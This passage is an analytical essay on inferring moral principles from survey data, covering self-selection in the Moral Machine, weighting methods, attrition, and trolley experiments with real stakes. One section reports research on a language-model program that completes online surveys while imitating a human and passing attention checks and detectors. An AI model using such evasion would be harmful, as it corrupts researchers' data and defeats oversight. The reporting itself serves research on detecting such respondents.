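Even honest answers can mislead when the people who give them differ from the people an analyst wants to describe. The Moral Machine's 2.3 million visitors were self-selected. People who enjoy puzzles about runaway cars are more likely to play than people who find them distasteful, and the two groups may also disagree about whom to save. Recruiting more people who enjoy the puzzles would not show how the others would answer.

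### Who turned up

Most of what we know about the Moral Machine's visitors comes from its optional survey, which about one in five filled in. Roughly 70 percent of them were men, most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues found that average preferences were similar among survey-takers and in the full data, so the survey-takers were probably not very unusual among the visitors.

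The team also defended the sample, arguing that it resembles the online, technically minded people who are most likely to buy self-driving cars early. This is a good argument for a carmaker that wants to know its customers, but a weaker one for a rule about whom cars should hit, because that rule also affects pedestrians who have no interest in self-driving cars.

Visitors to YourMorals.org also chose to take part, but probably for a different reason. The Moral Machine spread as a game, while questionnaires about values should appeal most to people who already like thinking about morality and politics. That could be a bigger problem for research on political disagreement, because if people with strong political views are more likely to visit, the site's liberals and conservatives will look further apart than ordinary ones. Similar results from the two sites would only modestly confirm a finding,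 since both miss people who are offline, busy or bored by surveys.

### How a tiny correlation ruins a huge sample

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the difference between a sample's average and the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's opinion and whether they answered. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero because opinion doesn't affect who gets picked.

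Suppose an analyst uses 2.3 million visitors to describe 5 billion people, and ρ is 0.005. Then f is 0.00046, √((1 − f)/f) is 46.6, and the error is 0.005 × 46.6 = 0.23 standard deviations. A random sample of about 18 people would typically be off by the same amount. If the analyst treated the visitors as a random sample, the calculated standard error would be about 1/350 of the actual error. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for this false confidence, which grows with the amount of data.

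An error of this size could reverse some findings but not others. If we treat each visitor as giving one answer and assume the error inflated every result, the roughly 75 percent who spared the young would correspond to about 63 percent of the population, still a clear majority. The 53 percent who left the car on course would correspond to about 41 percent, a minority.

The correlation of 0.005 is only an assumption. Nobody can calculate the actual correlation from the Moral Machine data, because the data include only people who answered. Meng could estimate it for the 2016 American presidential election because survey answers could later be compared with the votes. For people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, also about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample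 of about 400.

The same correlation reduces the effective sample size more in the Moral Machine example because it implies much stronger selection there. On a question that splits the population evenly, people with one view would have to be 1.6 times as likely to visit as people with the other. In the election example, the ratio is only 1.1. If the Moral Machine's ratio were also 1.1, its correlation would be about 0.001, and its visitors would be as informative as 400 randomly chosen people rather than 18. Both numbers are far below 2.3 million. For most of the nine preferences, I find a ratio of 1.1 easier to believe than 1.6.

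The correlation can also differ from question to question. Visitors might be typical in preferring humans to pets but unusual in how they judge jaywalkers, so a successful check on one question doesn't validate the whole survey.

### Weighting the answers

The usual remedy is poststratification, which gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Awad and colleagues tried it by sorting their American respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education. They used 15 million census records to find each cell's share of the population, then weighted everyone in the cell by that share divided by the cell's share of the sample. If older women are 26 percent of the population but 6 percent of the sample, each one counts 26/6 = 4.3 times.

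The team dropped 20 of the 300 cells because the sample had nobody in them. These cells contained less than 4 percent of the people in the census data. Weighting hardly changed the strongest effects, and it noticeably changed only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers.

Cells with only a few people also give unreliable averages. In a cell of four people, one careless click changes the average by 25 percentage points, and a large weight magnifies the error. Multilevel regression with poststratification deals with this in three steps.

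First, the analyst fits a hierarchical model that predicts answers from characteristics such as age, gender and education. The model pulls each cell's average towards the value predicted from similar cells. Suppose a cell contains four older women without a degree, and three of them (75 percent) spare the young, while the prediction from the rest of the data is 50 percent. If cells typically differ from such predictions by 10 percentage points, the estimate for this cell is about 53 percent. If the cell contained 400 women and the same 75 percent spared the young, the estimate would be about 74 percent.

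Second, the analyst uses the model to predict the answer for every cell, including the empty ones. Third, the analyst multiplies each prediction by the cell's share of the population and adds up the results. Here is an invented example with only four cells:

| Cell | Share of sample | Share of population | Estimated share who spare the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 55% | 25% | 80% |
| Younger women | 25% | 25% | 76% |
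| Older men | 14% | 24% | 66% |
| Older women | 6% | 26% | 60% |

With the sample's own mix of people, the overall figure is 76 percent. With the population's mix, it is 70 percent.

Neither method can correct for differences between people in the same cell. The 60 percent for older women comes from older women who played an online game about car crashes. If the true figure for all older women were 40 percent, the correct total would be 65 percent, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting depends on the assumption that players answer as other people in the same cell would. They also matched the sample to the census in only one country and on only four characteristics, which didn't include religion or politics.

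Weighting the sample by age, gender, education and income changed the results little because these traits barely predicted people's choices. The check shows that having too many young men did little to distort the results, but it gives very little evidence about bias from an unmeasured trait, such as a taste for cold calculation, that might both bring people to the site and influence their answers.

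Combining countries also requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Counting visitors equally gives the most influence to countries where the site was popular. Counting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues think each choice is defensible and open to criticism. The choice depends on what the average is for, so census data can't settle it.

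### The same dilemmas in other samples

A better test is to ask similar questions of people recruited another way. The largest cross-national study of trolley dilemmas, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), doesn't quite do this, because its 70,000 volunteers came from the Moral Machine's own website. About a third of them were young, college-educated men.

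A study in 42 countries compared three trolley dilemmas. In "Switch", the trolley can be diverted onto a side track. In "Loop", the side track rejoins the main one, and the diverted trolley stops only because it hits a worker. In "Footbridge", a large man can be pushed in front of the trolley. Averaged across countries, 81 percent of respondents favoured the sacrifice in Switch, 72 percent in Loop and 51 percent in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

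Other samples support that order. An earlier survey of random samples of 1,000 people also found more support for Switch than for Loop in the United States, China and Russia. The Many Labs 2 collaboration found a statistically significant difference in the same direction in 11 of 19 countries. The difference was not significant in the other eight, and in two of those it was in the opposite direction, but these countries had smaller samples.

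*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago et al., 2022) reports a study run by many laboratories in 45 countries. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in every one of these countries were more willing to sacrifice someone in the switch case than in the footbridge case. Bago and colleagues also tested why, and found that people in Western, Eastern and Southern countries objected more to a sacrifice that required personal force, such as a push. In Western countries, this objection also depended on whether the harm was intended. Elsewhere, the evidence for this interaction between force and intention was inconclusive and changed with the rules for excluding participants.

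So the order of the dilemmas looks reliable, but the level of support for each doesn't. Only 11 percent of Hauser and colleagues' web volunteers thought it permissible to shove a man in front of a train, while 51 percent of Awad and colleagues' respondents chose the push in Footbridge. The questions differed, and Awad and colleagues cite evidence that younger generations accept such sacrifices more readily, but they also say that the make-up of their sample may have contributed. The 51 percent is the least trustworthy number in the study, so it is weak evidence of what people in general think about pushing someone off a bridge.

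The evidence on differences between countries is mixed. Chinese participants were less willing than Americans to sacrifice one person in both the volunteer data and the survey with random samples. But in the volunteer data, support was unusually high in the United States for a Western country and unusually low in China for an Eastern one, so studies comparing only these two countries probably exaggerate the gap between East and West. The Moral Machine found a stronger preference for saving more lives in individualistic countries, while Bago and colleagues found no strong link between individualism and trolley judgments. If the people who find an English-language game are richer or more cosmopolitan in one country than in another, some apparent cultural differences will reflect who visited the site. Translating it into nine more languages should have reduced this problem but not removed it.

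Even a sample from 45 countries leaves out many ways of life. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that Indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua preferred utilitarian answers less strongly than Canadians did. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of utilitarian answers among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Two small communities that seldom appear in web samples can therefore differ in opposite directions, so no single adjustment for "non-Western" people would fit both.

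Awad and colleagues took the shared order as a sign of basic cognitive processes, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* cautions that it might also come from norms that all these societies share. None of these trolley studies tested the Moral Machine's more controversial results, such as the preferences for the young and for people of high status, so their support for its method doesn't extend to those results.

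### The people who come back

Repeated sessions produce better individual profiles, but they also filter the sample a second time. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, 132 of the 1,227 valid participants remained by the fifth session.

Suppose 30 percent of the people who start a study are patient. From one session to the next, 90 percent of the patient people return, compared with half of the others. By the fifth session, only 24 percent of the original participants are left, and 82 percent of them are patient. If patient people repeat their answers 90 percent of the time and impatient people 70 percent, the average repeat rate is 76 percent among those who started but 86 percent among those who finished. The researchers would overestimate how stable moral judgments are because the less consistent participants were more likely to drop out.

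The analyst can check for this by comparing the first-session answers of people who stayed and people who left. If the answers differ, the analyst can give more weight to the people who stayed but resemble those who left, though this again assumes that similar people would have given similar answers in later sessions. If the answers don't differ, the people who stayed may still be unusual in ways that can't be seen in one session, such as how quickly they change their minds.

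More people return when they are paid to, but payment also attracts people who mainly want the money, and some of them can now earn it faster.

### Answers written by language models

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes a program he built that takes online surveys by itself. It gives each simulated respondent an age, gender, education, income and state, then uses a language model to choose answers that fit that person and are consistent with earlier answers. It pauses as if reading, moves the mouse like a human and makes occasional typos. Running mainly on OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken, it passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

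Westwood's program is especially troublesome for research on moral profiles because it stores its earlier answers, which helps it stay consistent. Excluding inconsistent respondents would therefore remove careless people but not the program. Its answers could also reflect the language model's training instead of any human's view. On a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, it never endorsed two items, which Westwood suspects is due to the model's built-in restrictions on socially undesirable statements. A respondent that always avoided disreputable answers would appear to have unusually firm principles.

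This shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that finishing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel that checks devices and tracks each member's behaviour over time. They also distinguish people who use a chatbot to help with their answers from programs that act alone. Both distinctions are useful, although one of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific and another used to advise it.

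The evidence is fairly clear that chatbot use among survey participants varies widely by panel. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use in their written answers, such as pasted text. They suspected fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific of using chatbots, and more than 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm any individual case, but detection errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Asking people on Prolific not to use AI seemed to eliminate chatbot use there. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but made the answers worse.

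Estimates for programs acting alone are lower. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged answers were so poor that the researchers attributed them to old-fashioned scripts. Their detector had correctly classified all 249 test surveys, half of them completed by chatbots, but Westwood points out that outsiders can't examine it. A low count could also mean that the detector missed the best programs. In Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, text detectors easily caught simple chatbot use, but did little better than chance against programs that imitated a whole person. Those programs still left traces in their behaviour, and combining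 several of these traces worked considerably better.

Respondents are probably less likely to use chatbots in moral surveys that rely on clicks, since clicking on a patient is quicker than asking a chatbot which one to choose. Profiles based on people's own words are much more vulnerable to chatbot use, and both methods are vulnerable to a program that can complete the whole survey.

Human respondents also cheat. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in survey accounts, in which people pose as residents of countries where they don't live. Weighting can increase the resulting error. If someone falsely claims to be an older woman in the four-cell example, the analyst will count that person's answers 4.3 times.

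### A skewed group and one person's profile

Suppose a hospital wants to infer the moral principles of Ruth, a 70-year-old patient who would never have visited the Moral Machine. It asks her eight questions and uses a hierarchical model fitted to web volunteers, whose average weight on sparing the young is 1.0. The true average among patients like Ruth is 0.2. Based on her answers alone, her estimated weight would be zero.

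As before, the variance within the group is 0.25, and the variance of the estimate from her own answers is 1.0 after eight questions and falls as she answers more.

| Ruth's answers | Estimate using volunteers | Estimate using patients like her |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 128 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

After eight questions, the hospital would conclude that Ruth clearly favours the young. Ruth is typical of her group, but her profile is wrong because the model drew on answers from a different group, whereas Jonas's was wrong because he disagreed with most of his own.

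A skewed sample can also make a group look too uniform. If the volunteers' weights had a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the model would pull Ruth's estimate even closer to their average, raising it to 0.91 after eight questions. Answers from many copies of one language model could have the same effect, because they would resemble each other more than people's answers do.

Applying census weights to the final average wouldn't help Ruth, because her profile would still start from the volunteers' average. The hospital could let the group average depend on age, gender and other characteristics, as in the first step of multilevel regression with poststratification. This works if the older women in the sample resemble her. The hospital could also ask 100 randomly chosen patients like Ruth eight questions each. If they all answered, their average weight would have a standard error of about 0.11,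 while the volunteers' average is off by 0.8 however many volunteer.

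## Does the inferred profile describe the person?

The hospital doesn't know Ruth's true weights, but it can check whether her profile predicts her later answers, whether it matches what she says matters to her, whether it predicts what she does when somebody really stands to lose something, and whether the weights measure what their names suggest. A profile can pass one of these tests and fail another.

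### Predicting new answers

When an analyst holds back some of a person's answers and tries to predict them, answers from the same session are the easiest because the person was in the same mood and used the same shortcuts. Answers from a later session are harder to predict, and answers about unfamiliar cases, such as patients with six children when the survey described patients with at most two, are probably harder still.

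Keswani and colleagues fitted small neural networks to single sessions of their kidney study and used them to predict each person's answers in later sessions. For networks trained on the first session, the estimated error rate started at 14 percent for the most stable group and 24 percent for the least stable.

An error rate of 14 percent may be better than it sounds, because nobody can reliably predict an answer that the respondent keeps changing. If Maria picks patient A nine times out of ten when shown a certain pair, the best prediction is always A, which is right 90 percent of the time. Even a perfect description of how she thinks couldn't do better unless it also captured what makes her answers vary.

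Her accuracy ceiling is therefore her response stability, averaged over the test questions, which can be higher than her repeat rate in a simple retest. Here are two versions of Maria who both repeat 85 percent of their answers:

| How Maria answers | Answers repeated | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives her usual answer 92% of the time on every question | 85% | 92% |
| Never changes her answer on 70% of questions, flips a coin on the other 30% | 85% | 85% |

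In the first row, two answers match if both are her usual one (0.92 × 0.92) or neither is (0.08 × 0.08). For two-way choices, a repeat rate of 85 percent always implies a ceiling between 85 and about 92 percent.

The ceiling also depends on the questions. Keswani and colleagues' repeated cases had ceilings of roughly 80 to 94 percent, but most of those cases were deliberately hard, and a random pair of patients is often easier. The 90 percent accuracy that Cousins and colleagues achieved with a plain weighted sum may be close to the limit, but knowing how close would require repeating the same random pairs. The median R-squared of 0.47 in the Clearer Thinking study is also hard to interpret without repeated ratings. If a participant's first and second ratings of the scenarios correlated at 0.6, we couldn't expect any model to exceed an R-squared of 0.6.

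Maria's profile should also predict her answers better than a stranger's profile does, since Boerstler and colleagues' models of different people agreed on 73 percent of kidney choices. A simple check is to predict her answers with Omar's weights. If his weights predict them almost as well as hers do, her profile mostly describes what people in general think.

Keswani and colleagues' results suggest that individual profiles contain something personal. GPT-2, a language model, was trained on everyone's pooled answers and made more errors than the individual networks in all four stability groups. But GPT-2 is tiny and very old by current standards, so some of the difference may be due to the model instead of the pooling. Even a profile that reached the ceiling could be wrong about how Maria decides, since different rules can fit the same answers.

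### Matching what people say matters

After the fifth and last session, Keswani and colleagues also asked participants to rate how strongly each of the eight patient features had influenced them, from −3 to 3, and to rank the features by influence. Participants could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with each feature's importance in the fitted models, measured by how much it contributed to the models' predictions.

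People with stable answers gave ratings of each feature's influence that were furthest from the fitted importances. Their choices depended on very few features, but they reported being influenced by more. People with unstable answers used many features and reported that they did.

This evidence is fairly weak. Only the 132 people who finished all five sessions answered these questions, and the difference between the groups was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The researchers found no significant differences between the groups when they compared rankings or the features people mentioned in their own words. These tests also compare groups with each other, so they would give the same result whether everyone described themselves well or badly.

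The rating scale may explain part of the mismatch. Suppose one feature accounts for 90 percent of Maria's fitted importance and another for 10 percent. If she gives the first a 3, she has to give the second at least a 1 to acknowledge its influence. The researchers would convert those ratings to shares of 75 and 25 percent. If she also gives a 1 to two features that she noticed but never acted on, the top feature's share falls to 50 percent, even though her ranking could still be accurate.

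A mismatch can also mean two different things. The survey asked what had influenced people's decisions, not what should have. If Maria's choices depend heavily on drinking and she doesn't mention it, she may not have noticed its influence. If she says drinking influenced her but should not have, she is aware of its influence and disagrees with her own choices. An analyst has to ask both questions to tell these cases apart.

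### Real mice and real people

Answers to hypothetical dilemmas might predict other hypothetical answers very well but predict behavior poorly. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) tested this. Students first rated how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory and found two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

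Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 84 percent pressed the button. Of 83 others who only imagined it, 66 percent said they would. The ratings predicted the imagined choice. Each one-unit increase in approval of sacrifices multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14, enough to raise a 66 percent chance to 81 percent. For the real choice, it multiplied the odds by 1.35, enough to raise an 84 percent chance to 88 percent, and an increase that small could easily be due to chance.

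The ratings did predict how students felt about the real choice. Those who approved more of sacrifices in the questionnaire had fewer doubts about their decision and felt less uncomfortable making it.

Bostyn et al. concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour, and four research teams published commentaries. In the most damaging statistical criticism, *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result for one group and a non-significant result for another don't show that the groups differ. When Evans and Brandt tested the difference directly, it wasn't significant.

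In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this but said the study was too small for such a test. They calculated that it had an 80 percent chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.74 for the real choice. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence against a strong link between hypothetical answers and this behaviour, but it can't rule out a weak one. It also can't show that the questionnaire predicts real choices less well than imagined ones.

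The students may also have doubted that the shocks were real. On average they were 55 percent certain that none would happen, although only 12 were completely certain. Bostyn et al. found the same results when they left out the sceptics, and no sign that scepticism changed the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour. Still, someone who thinks the shocks are probably fake is making a partly hypothetical choice. The questionnaire also asked what was morally appropriate, while the button recorded what people did, so some of the gap between answers and behaviour may reflect the difference between judging and acting rather than between imagined and real choices.

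Bostyn and a larger team later ran a version of the experiment with people instead of mice. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful electric shocks or have a third person shocked instead. These shocks were real, and the people receiving them were working with the researchers. Participants who wanted to redirect the shock had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder.

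According to the study's abstract, people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did two weeks later. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, an essay for general readers. The study is better evidence than the mouse experiment because it had four times as many participants and the victims were human. It suggests that the link is real but weak.

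Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn adds that the first choice did not predict the second. Two-thirds of people could still have repeated their choice if one option was much more popular. If 80 percent of people chose it each time, two unrelated choices would differ 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

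The switching is a problem for profiles because most moral surveys treat each case as independent of earlier ones. If a participant shocks one person and then shocks the other two, a model that only counts victims would treat these choices as inconsistent, even though the participant could be firmly following a rule about taking turns. Other participants gave reasons that a standard survey would also miss, such as that two people in pain at least have each other.

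### A trolley that destroys bonuses

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, the economist Dickinson (2026) tested the link over a much longer period by inviting back people who had judged hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. The 301 who took part saw 15 scenarios in which a trolley was heading towards bags of money, each representing another participant's $1 bonus. They could do nothing or pull a lever to send the trolley down a side track, where it would destroy any bonuses there. Each track had zero, one, three or five bonuses. Dickinson carried out randomly chosen scenarios for real, and the person deciding always kept their own bonus.

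He labelled people by their behaviour in the money game and checked whether they were more likely to get a given label if their answers to the hypothetical dilemmas had given them the same one. The last column shows how often a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would occur by chance if there were no link.

| Behaviour in the money game | Increase in probability | By chance |
|---|---|---|
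| Always destroyed as few bonuses as possible | 13 points | 0.3% |
| The same, counting only scenarios with bonuses on both tracks | 7 points | 5.8% |
| At least once did nothing when pulling the lever would have saved more | 18 points | 3.5% |
| At least once pulled the lever when it saved nothing overall | 13 points | 7.2% |

The 13-point increase in the first row is impressive after such a long gap, given how many people change their answers within a week. But the evidence for that link is weaker in the second row, which is closest to a real moral dilemma because saving some bonuses means destroying others.

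Neither result would help much in predicting one person's behaviour. About 87 percent of participants always minimised the losses when there were bonuses on both tracks. The best prediction is therefore that everyone will do this, and a difference of 7 points wouldn't change that prediction for anybody. The same is true of the mouse experiment, where nearly everyone pressed the button.

Choices about destroying $1 bonuses can show whether someone is willing to impose a small loss on one stranger to spare several others the same loss, but they can't show much about killing. Nobody has to touch a victim or imagine a grieving family, and the researcher has only just handed out the money that is lost. Someone who destroys one bonus to save five could consistently refuse to kill one person to save five, because they think it is wrong to trade lives. Refusing even to redirect the trolley from five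 bonuses to one is more informative, since it suggests a general reluctance to intervene, or confusion about the task.

Dickinson acknowledges that the stakes were low and suggests varying them. If the link stayed about as strong when the bonus rose from $1 to $100, we would have more reason to expect it to hold for serious decisions too. For life-and-death decisions, though, researchers will probably always have to extrapolate.

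### Concern for the greater good, or less aversion to harm?

A profile can predict a person's judgments well and still have the wrong label. Someone who approves of sacrificing one person to save five usually gets a high score for utilitarianism. But utilitarianism also requires impartial concern for everyone's welfare, which may mean giving up one's own money, or even a limb, for strangers. Trolley dilemmas don't test for this, because the respondent doesn't have to give up anything.

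Guy Kahane and colleagues argued in 2015 that approving of these sacrifices doesn't reflect impartial concern for the greater good. In their studies, approval was associated with antisocial traits rather than with signs of unusual generosity towards distant strangers. In 2018 they introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-item questionnaire that scores two attitudes separately. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should make large sacrifices to help others, including strangers. Instrumental harm is the view that hurting innocent people can be right if it leads to a better outcome. People with more psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm and lower on impartial beneficence.

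A single trolley score doesn't separate concern for others from willingness to harm someone. Omar may give away half his income but refuse to push anyone in front of a trolley, while Leo approves of the push because harming somebody doesn't bother him much. The score would make Leo look like the utilitarian.

Paul Conway and colleagues replied in 2018 that the problem lies mostly in the traditional way of scoring the dilemmas. They used process dissociation, which adds cases where the harm isn't worth it. With this method, antisocial people differed from others mainly in their weaker aversion to harm, and a stronger response to consequences was associated with signs of moral concern. Philosophers who accepted consequentialist theories were also more likely to approve of the sacrifices, as you would expect if the dilemmas measure something about utilitarianism.

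This is a strong reply to the charge that trolley answers reflect only callousness. It doesn't show that one score can measure all of utilitarianism, because even a perfect measure of how Maria responds to consequences in these cases wouldn't show what she herself would give up. The disagreement is partly about which cases matter. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, presents trolley cases as similar to practical problems such as vaccines that harm a few people and save many more. Kahane suggests in his commentary there that the moral dilemmas we care about go far beyond such cases.

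The experiments with real consequences complicate the argument about callousness. In the mouse study, students with more psychopathic traits approved more of hypothetical sacrifices (a correlation of 0.24), but these traits didn't predict who pressed the button. This suggests that the link between psychopathy and utilitarian answers may partly come from asking about imaginary victims. Bostyn et al. took the result as a sign that people who pressed the button cared about the greater good, but the lack of a link to psychopathic traits doesn't show that they had this motive.

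Dickinson similarly found that dark personality traits, such as sadism and narcissism, didn't make people more likely to act immorally in the money game. The results for cognitive reflection, a tendency to question one's first intuition, are even harder to reconcile with a single label for each person. People with higher scores were more likely to count as utilitarian in the money game but less likely to do so in the earlier hypothetical dilemmas. If the two tasks measured the same principle, the correlation should at least have had the same sign in both.

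The safest label for a profile stays as close as possible to the wording of the question. "Approves of killing one person to save several" is clumsier than "utilitarian", but it doesn't imply that Leo gives to charity.

### When a weight and a considered view conflict

Suppose the weight on past crimes inferred from Maria's choices is large and negative, and it predicts her new answers well. When the analyst shows it to her, she says that a criminal record should never affect anyone's medical care. She has thought about this carefully and doesn't change her mind. Is her principle the one that fits her choices or the one she defends?

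There is a good case for describing Maria by her choices rather than by the principles she states. People can endorse equal treatment without giving anything up, and they often find reasons only after they have judged. If Maria passes over patients with convictions every time the decision is close, those patients get no protection from her belief in equal treatment. Someone who wants to know how she would behave on a hospital committee should pay attention to what she chooses.

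The best reply is that choices also express prejudice, habit and fatigue. A manager who keeps hiring people of his own race doesn't necessarily hold the principle that they deserve the jobs. He may be ashamed when he sees the figures, which makes sense only if he has a standard that he failed to meet. Anyone who trusts behaviour over words should also be wary of treating survey clicks as behaviour. Clicking on a hypothetical patient has as little consequence for the respondent as stating a belief, and the experiments with shocks and bonuses found only modest links between such answers and real decisions.

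On the rival view, Maria's principle is the one she endorses after reflection. This view explains how people can violate their own principles, and why some of the kidney interviewees felt conflicted when a fact they had dismissed kept influencing them. The rules people endorse can also affect their judgments. In Bartels (2008), *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, people judged policies that would knowingly harm something to prevent greater harm. When they saw one decision at a time, their support for moral rules against causing harm affected how much they approved of the policies.

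But reflection may not lead to one stable answer. When Bartels's participants evaluated doing harm and allowing it side by side, their approval was affected by the total amount of harm but not by whether the harm was done or allowed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the cases people had just judged could change which principles they endorsed, and that encouraging people to reflect didn't remove the effects of order. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Bartels quotes, was prepared to bet that the more realistic the examples became, the more people would accept the utilitarian answer on reflection, though his opponents could bet the opposite.

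Defenders of endorsement can say that a view counts as Maria's principle only if she still holds it after hearing good objections and seeing the cases in different orders. That is a sensible standard, and when she meets it, endorsement is the better candidate for the word "principle". The drawback is that she may have only a leaning, and no principle, on many questions.

A third view accepts this and adds that people partly build their moral judgments while answering, so there may be no finished principle for the analyst to discover. Experiments show that a few minutes of questions can create something that looks like a principle. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save, with each group shown as figures inside the spots of a die. For 30 rounds the groups were equal in size, and some participants were told "correct" whenever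 they followed an arbitrary rule, such as saving the group whose die had more spots. They learned the rule and kept following it after the feedback stopped.

In a second experiment, with 240 people, one group became larger than the other after the training. Among those whose rule favoured the smaller group, participants trained to prefer more spots saved the larger group 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 89 percent for people who had received no feedback. The better they had learned the rule, the less often they saved the larger group (a correlation of −0.63). An analyst who saw only the later answers might conclude that some of these people gave a large weight to a feature that had meant nothing to them half an hour earlier.

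The strongest objection is that participants may have treated the feedback as the rules of a game and never believed that spots mattered morally. Participants also usually chose to save more lives, even when their training favored the other choice, which suggests that something other than the training influenced them. Respondents in the kidney study almost never changed their answers to the easiest cases, and some of Dickinson's participants showed the same tendencies after more than four years. These patterns would be very hard to explain if people built every judgment from nothing.

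Construction is therefore most plausible for close calls and unfamiliar questions, and a judgment Maria constructs is no less her own. She may have believed for years that a patient's children matter without ever wondering whether six children should count for more than two. When an analyst asks, she has to work it out, and she may be starting to form a principle with her first answer, not reporting one she already held.
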